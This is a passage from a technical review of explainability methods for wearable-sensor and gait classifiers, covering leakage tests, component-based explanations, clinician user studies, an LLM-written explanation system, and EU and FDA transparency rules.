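Passing this test does not rule out leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) found that some models designed to allow leakage respond to corrections at least as well as other models, while other leakage-allowing models stop responding. One reason they stop may be that the extra information travels by a route the correction doesn't change. The paper argues that leakage can be benign when the named concepts are incomplete, because it keeps the model accurate. This is a reasonable argument for allowing leakage, but the leaked information leaves part of the decision unexplained.

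A second test, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), can find some of the leakage that the first one misses. The developer trains one simple classifier on the correct concept values and another on the predicted values. If their F1 scores are 0.80 and 0.90 respectively, the predicted values contain information about the label that the correct values do not.

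Both tests need the correct concept values. X-CHAR's datasets include the correct steps, so researchers could adapt the tests to it. The Parkinson's network has no correct values to compare with, because nobody defined its concepts in advance.

### Components with fixed definitions

Training cannot hide information in a concept that a fixed formula computes. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, use such formulas to explain networks that process raw signals from a wristband or ankle band. They divide each signal into components that can be put back together to recreate it:

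| Signal | Components |
| --- | --- |
| Magnitude of acceleration | Mean level, outlying movements, remaining activity |
| Heart rate | Mean level, variability |
| Skin conductance | Mean level, slow changes, fast responses |
| Skin temperature | Mean level, rises, falls |

To explain a prediction, a program gives every component a weight of 1 and then lowers the weights as far as it can without changing the network's output much. With x_w for the signal rebuilt from the weighted components and M for the network, it minimises

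mean(w) + 25 × max(0, |M(x_w) − M(x)| − 0.01)

Removing one of the 11 components lowers the first term by 1/11, or about 0.09. If this changes the output from 0.90 to 0.87, the second term rises by 25 × 0.02 = 0.5, so the program keeps the component. For one epileptic seizure that the network detected correctly, the weights are above zero for the mean and variability of heart rate and for outlying movements and activity, and zero for skin conductance and temperature.

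Despite the paper's title, the network itself is not interpretable, as Kuschel and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison of methods. The method is closer to occlusion with named units than to X-CHAR. It does avoid a loss of accuracy, because the original network still makes the predictions. The researchers compared this network with two models that used summary values, on two tasks. One was to distinguish lying from stepping in 14 people, without acceleration data, and the other was to detect seizures in 37 patients. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

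| Task | Network on raw signals | Small neural network on features | Linear model on average components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying or stepping | 99.0 | 95.4 | 81.1 |
| Seizure or no seizure | 87.8 | 82.6 | 63.6 |

The linear model, the only interpretable one, was 18 and 24 points less accurate than the raw-signal network. This is evidence against Rudin's view, but not very strong, because the linear model received only the average of each component. A short rule with better features might have been much more accurate. For lying and stepping, the researchers also used the evaluation data to decide when to stop training and which network to keep, so the 99.0% is probably too high.

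The researchers measured faithfulness by replacing components with their training average and counting how many labels changed. For lying and stepping, replacing the most important component changed 51% of the labels, which left the network performing no better than chance. For seizures, replacing the most important component changed 10% of the labels, and replacing the top six changed 38%. They did not compare these results with random removal.

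They also replaced the components that the method had rated unimportant, which changed 0.2% of the labels in the first task and none in the second. This mainly shows that the optimisation worked, because the program sets the weights so that leaving these components out hardly affects the output.

The method revealed a possible shortcut. The classifier gave some weight to skin temperature when detecting seizures, although the researchers knew of no established link between the two. They suggest that blankets over patients' wrists may have affected the readings.

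Even without leakage from training, a component can contain more information than its name suggests. The "activity" component includes the size, rhythm and shape of most movements, and perhaps enough detail to identify the wearer. A high weight for activity therefore does not show which of these the network used. Kuschel and colleagues suggest separating rhythmic from irregular activity, which would help with the shaking in some seizures.

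### Using attributions to design a transparent model

A complex model can also help a developer build a simpler one. In *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models From High-Dimensional Data*, Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) did this to predict falls and related injuries. They used health records, not sensor data, from 220,341 people aged 50 or over in Scotland, 3.85% of whom had a fall or related injury within a year.

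In one study, researchers first trained a random survival forest, a random forest that predicts the time until an event, and explained it with SHAP. They then used the SHAP values to improve a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline risk by a factor for each predictor. If a predictor's coefficient is 0.3, for example, each additional unit multiplies the risk by e^0.3, or about 1.35.

Based on the SHAP values, the new model left out 15 of the 59 candidate predictors, used curved relationships for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, and let the effect of age depend on conditions such as stroke and osteoporosis. These changes raised the concordance index from 0.715 to 0.719. The index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who fell sooner had the higher predicted risk, so the new model ordered about four more pairs in every 1,000 correctly. The 95% confidence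 interval for the improvement was 0.001 to 0.007, so the gain is probably real but very small.

The method was more useful with all 409 available predictors: the index rose from 0.713 to 0.722, while the number of parameters fell from 423 to 129. Those 129 parameters are still far more than a person can consider at once, though anyone can inspect each coefficient.

This approach depends less on whether the attributions are faithful, because the forest does not make the final predictions. A useless predictor chosen using SHAP may make the Cox model less accurate, but the model's coefficients still show exactly how it calculates risk.

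Developers could try the same with movement data. For example, a developer could follow up Filtjens and colleagues' relevance maps by building a model that predicts freezing of gait from two or three features, including the largest knee angle during each swing. The developer could then compare this model with the network on new patients. If the simple model is nearly as accurate, clinicians could use it instead and check each prediction against an angle in degrees.

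## Presenting explanations to clinicians, patients and regulators

An angle in degrees is easy to pass on to a clinician, but most explanations of activity classifiers are harder to use. Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. To find out whether it helps, researchers need to specify who will use it and for which decisions, and measure whether those decisions improve.

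### What developers, clinicians and patients need

Developers need detailed explanations to find faults they can fix. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics*, or CLIX-M, suggests comparing the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions. For example, if relevance at zero frequency is common in false alarms but rare in correct detections, the network may be misreading posture.

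Clinicians have less time and need to decide whether to act on the output for a particular patient. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a review of research with health professionals, found that they wanted to understand a model's decision rules in familiar terms and to know when it makes errors. An attribution map for a single window does not explain those rules or show when the model makes errors.

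Patients may want to know what else could have caused the result, what will happen next and how to have it checked. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. Suppose a network labels someone's gait as impaired, and a test like the one described earlier shows that it responded mainly to uneven steps. A developer might present this to each group as follows:

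| Recipient | What to present |
| --- | --- |
| Developer | Signed scores for every sample and channel, computed with two baselines, and the same maps for windows that the network labelled wrongly |
| Clinician | "The network responded mainly to uneven steps. It misses about half of the people who walk very slowly." |
| Patient | "Your steps were less even than most people's. This can have several causes, including tiredness, so your physiotherapist will examine your walking before deciding anything." |

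### How to tell whether an explanation helps

Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommend comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. They also recommend measuring how often people detect errors, how long they take and how much effort they use, as well as their opinions.

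An invented example shows why opinions and agreement are not enough. A classifier labels the gait of 100 patients as impaired or normal and is right about 80 of them. Clinicians see each label and either accept or change it.

| Condition | Correct labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels rejected (of 20) | Agreement with the classifier | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 70 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
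| Persuasive explanation | 78 | 2 | 96% | 80% |
| Useful explanation | 76 | 14 | 82% | 90% |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement by 16 points but doesn't improve the decisions. Clinicians miss 18 of the 20 errors instead of 10, though they might well report more trust in the system. Only the useful explanation makes clinicians more accurate than the classifier alone.

People given explanations seem to rarely make better decisions than the AI alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a group of studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, but people with explanations never did better than the AI alone. The AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people, so participants could have improved just by accepting more of its answers. In other studies, explanations did not improve decisions.

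### User studies with sensor data

Few studies of sensor explanations measure the decisions people make with them. In *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (2020), seven therapists from four hospitals used a system that assessed recorded arm exercises by 15 stroke survivors. The system scored range of motion, smoothness and compensation (using other parts of the body to make up for a weak arm). It explained its scores with movement features, images of important moments and plots of joint paths, and compared each patient's affected side with their unaffected side.

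The therapists could check their own assessments against these measurements, and the study reports that this increased their trust in the system and made it more useful to them. Comparing the affected arm with the patient's other arm is sensible because it gives the therapist a reference that fits the individual. But greater trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy, and seven therapists are too few to show reliably whether the measurements helped them catch more of its mistakes.

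The user studies described earlier, by Das and colleagues and in *BioGait-VLM*, also measured opinions. In *Explainable AI in healthcare*, Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies, ten of them in rehabilitation, and found that few of those ten rigorously tested how explanations affected clinicians' or patients' decisions.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study outside movement sensing, 24 intensive-care clinicians talked through their decisions while using an AI system that recommended sepsis treatments. Explanations made the system seem more useful and made the clinicians more confident in their own decisions, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it. A study this small could miss a modest effect, but if the decisions stayed the same, the extra confidence had no clear justification.

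### Fall-risk models: explanations without evaluation

*Interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence for wearable sensor-based fall risk assessment* (Samdani, Khan and colleagues, July 2026) reviews models that estimate older people's risk of falling. It covers 11 studies with 5,484 participants in total. Two of the studies used only clinical tests and questionnaires, so the review contains less evidence on wearable sensors than its title suggests.

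All 11 studies had to include an interpretable model or an explanation to qualify for the review. Five used models that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees, five used hybrids and one used a black box. Only two explained individual predictions as well as the model's overall behaviour. Samdani and colleagues write that the other nine gave only global explanations, but their table lists eight, plus one study that did not report the level of explanation.

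They also found, without giving a number, that few studies tested whether the explanations were stable when the input changed slightly or between rounds of cross-validation. None of the 11 studies tested its model on independent data from another site or period. A clinician would therefore have a list of important features without knowing whether the model works in their clinic or whether retraining it would change the list.

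The most consistent features were walking speed, stride length and variation in stride time, which clinicians already associate with falls. Samdani and colleagues take this agreement as support for the established risk factors. But some of it may be circular, because one study defined risk partly by how long people took to stand up, walk a short distance and sit down again, and the review counts that study among those that identified this test as a predictor.

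Samdani and colleagues are right that a global ranking is of limited use for an individual. Variable strides may be the strongest predictor on average but contribute nothing to one patient's score. They go too far, though, in suggesting that local SHAP or LIME scores could distinguish an uncomfortable prosthetic socket from a neurological problem. SHAP can show that slow walking raised a patient's score, but not why the patient walks slowly. A model with no information about the socket cannot separate the two causes. Even with that information, an attribution would only divide the model's score among its inputs, and a prosthetist would still have to adjust the socket and see whether the patient's walking improved.

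### Can an explanation justify one decision?

The best-known argument against relying on such explanations is that current methods can't show whether a decision about an individual patient is correct (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*). As with a highlighted footfall, a doctor who sees a heatmap of an X-ray still has to guess which feature of the highlighted area the model used and whether that feature was a good reason for the decision. People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used themselves.

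Explanations can also misrepresent how a model made its prediction, so a doctor who receives a strange one can't tell whether the prediction or the explanation is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to make a system safe. They point out that doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

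An explanation can make errors harder to notice. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports an experiment, cited by Ghassemi, in which people caught fewer obvious mistakes when they could see a model's formula. Ghassemi proposes instead telling doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because a patient differs from the people in its training data. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

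*Clinical deployment environments* accepts that explanations can't yet determine whether a recommendation is correct, but argues that they help developers find faults, hospitals manage risks and auditors check systems. For example, Aravindkumar and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital-specific metal markers in chest X-rays. In activity recognition, Grad-CAM exposed impossible jumps in Aquino and colleagues' recordings, and LRP helped to explain why Filtjens and colleagues' network missed some freezes.

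Ghassemi and colleagues also consider explanations useful for developing and auditing models, so the two positions differ mainly in how much priority they give explanations. For a decision about one patient, the case for validation is stronger. A clinician can use an error rate, such as a classifier missing half of very slow walkers, and a map of the patient's footfalls doesn't provide one. But validation measures only the errors that occur in the test data. If every test site lends patients the same phone, an explanation or an experiment on the model may be the only way to discover that the model relies on that phone.

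### When a language model writes the explanation

Text is easier to read than a heatmap, and language models can now write it from sensor data. Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-TS*, published in August 2026, try to base such text on attributions. They first train an ordinary activity classifier and compute two attribution maps for each training window, one with Integrated Gradients and one with SHAP. They scale both to be non-negative and combine them with a geometric mean:

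A = √(A_IG × A_SHAP)

If the two methods give a sample scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined score is 0.3, lower than the ordinary average of 0.5. Samples therefore tend to score highest on the combined map when both methods rate them highly.

A large language model, the "teacher", then receives the highest-scoring regions and the correct activity label. It writes an observation for each region, combines the observations into inferences about the movement, and ends with a summary and the label. Each inference lists the observations it is based on. A smaller language model, the "student", learns to produce the same kind of explanation from the sensor signal.

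The student averaged 84.4% accuracy on seven datasets, compared with 81.1% for the best specialist model. Rastogi and colleagues also trained a version that gave only the label. It averaged 79.0%, and they conclude that the structured accounts improve recognition. That difference comes from one dataset, USC-HAD, where the label-only version scored 23.8% and the full version 68.6%. On the other six, the label-only version averaged 88.2% and the full version 87.1%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the label-only version's low score on USC-HAD may have been due to a training failure.

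Five experts gave the accounts an average of 4.35 out of 5 for logical soundness and 4.15 for how well the signal supported them. In a separate blind test with 250 judgments, the experts preferred accounts from the attribution-based version 82.4% of the time and those from a version trained without attributions 8.0% of the time, with the rest ties. This is good evidence that attributions lead to accounts that experts prefer, but no one in the test was asked to make a decision using the accounts.

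The accounts may not explain the student's decisions. After training, nobody computes an attribution for a new window. The student writes what an account for such a window usually contains, and its label may depend on other parts of the signal. Because the student writes the label last, researchers could test this by changing the written observations before it produces the label and checking whether the label changes.

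The observations also have a weak basis. The published teacher prompt includes sensor names, times and importance scores, but no acceleration or rotation readings. A description such as "sharp peak then stabilizes" must therefore be a guess about the signal's shape, probably based on the activity given to the teacher. The student does receive the signal, but it is trained to reproduce these guesses.

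Rastogi and colleagues compared the student's observations with the teacher's and found an F1 score of only 21.5 out of 100. When they replaced the sensors in the teacher's accounts with wrong ones, the score did not fall (it was 22.7), so a match on this measure is poor evidence that an observation names the right sensor. The final summaries agreed much more often, in 76% of cases. A reader could easily find the summary convincing without noticing that the details behind it were unreliable.

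The text also hides uncertainty. The prompt forbids numbers and replaces importance scores with "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. These words reflect how a region's importance ranks, not the probability that the observation or the label is correct. In one example, the student's text described trunk rotation and forceful arm movement as a strong match for closing a heavy door, when the person was opening it. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that the same cues fit both actions. It would be more honest to report that the person was moving a door and that the signal did not show the direction.

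Clinicians may be especially vulnerable to such text. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared how clinicians used written explanations and saliency maps in a simulated clinical decision-support system. The written explanations led to severe overreliance, although they could help when combined with the maps. Written accounts of sensor data should therefore include the class probabilities, the main alternative and a link from each claim to the signal. Rastogi and colleagues say that their system should not be used clinically without separate validation.

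### What regulators ask for

The provisions in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are narrower than Samdani and colleagues suggest when they write that both require medical AI to be explainable.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for hospitals and other users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups and information that helps users interpret the output. The Act does not require heatmaps or any other attribution method. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much,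 which is a good reason to test for overreliance.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to listed uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services or setting health insurance prices. The Act covers medical devices separately, so the right would not normally apply to a classifier that only helps a doctor assess gait.

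The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its original timetable applied the high-risk requirements from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the current version for the dates that apply to them.

In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices. The principles are not legally binding. They recommend that manufacturers communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, as well as its logic "when available", so a manufacturer can follow them without explaining every prediction. They also recommend considering who needs each piece of information and when, which fits the evidence from user studies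 better than giving everyone the same map.

### A measure with a fixed definition

Drug regulators can avoid much of this difficulty by using a defined measure instead of a classifier's score. The European Medicines Agency has used one, the stride velocity 95th centile, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A sensor at the ankle records everyday walking, and software calculates the speed of each stride. In a hypothetical example, if someone takes 10,000 strides and 9,500 of them are no faster than 1.8 metres per second, that speed is the measure.

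The agency qualified the measure as a secondary endpoint for trials in 2019 and as a primary endpoint in 2023, for patients aged four and over who can still walk. An endpoint is an outcome that a trial uses to judge a treatment, and the primary endpoint is the main one. The qualification does not automatically extend to other diseases or uses.

A measure of the speed of a person's fastest strides has fixed units, and researchers can check it against cameras in a laboratory. A network's impaired-gait score, by contrast, could change if someone retrained the network. The speed measure still doesn't explain why someone has slowed down, and it would miss a symptom that leaves the fastest strides unchanged. A classifier may be more useful for detecting such symptoms, but its developers have to provide much more evidence about what its output means.

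### A model report

The following short report on a network that flags impaired gait is entirely invented. It is written for a clinic, so the technical attribution settings would go in a separate checklist like the one described earlier.

| Item | Report |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Helps physiotherapists decide who needs a full gait assessment. It does not diagnose a disease. |
| Suitable patients | Adults who can walk for two minutes without help, with a phone in a belt at the waist. |
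| Evidence | Trained on 400 people at three hospitals. Tested on 200 people at a fourth hospital, with different phones. |
| Accuracy | Flagged 82 of 100 people with impaired gait and 12 of 100 without it. |
| Meaning of a flag | If 10% of a clinic's patients have impaired gait, about 43% of those flagged will have it. |
| Known weakness | Missed 9 of the 20 people with impaired gait who walked slowest. |
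| Simpler alternative | A rule based only on variation in step time flagged 78 of 100 people with impaired gait and 14 of 100 without it. |
| Explanation | Making the gaps between steps equal removed the flag for 70 of the 82 people correctly flagged. A similar distortion that left the gaps unchanged removed it for 6. |
| Limits of the explanation | It does not show why someone's steps are uneven. For the other 12 people, the reason for the flag is unknown. |
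| Effect on users | Twenty physiotherapists each judged 60 recordings, including 12 that the network had labelled wrongly. On average, they corrected 5.5 of these errors without the explanation and 5.7 with it, which is not a clear benefit. |
| Information for patients | "The phone recorded uneven steps. This can have many causes, and the result may be wrong. A physiotherapist will examine your walking, and you can ask to repeat the test." |
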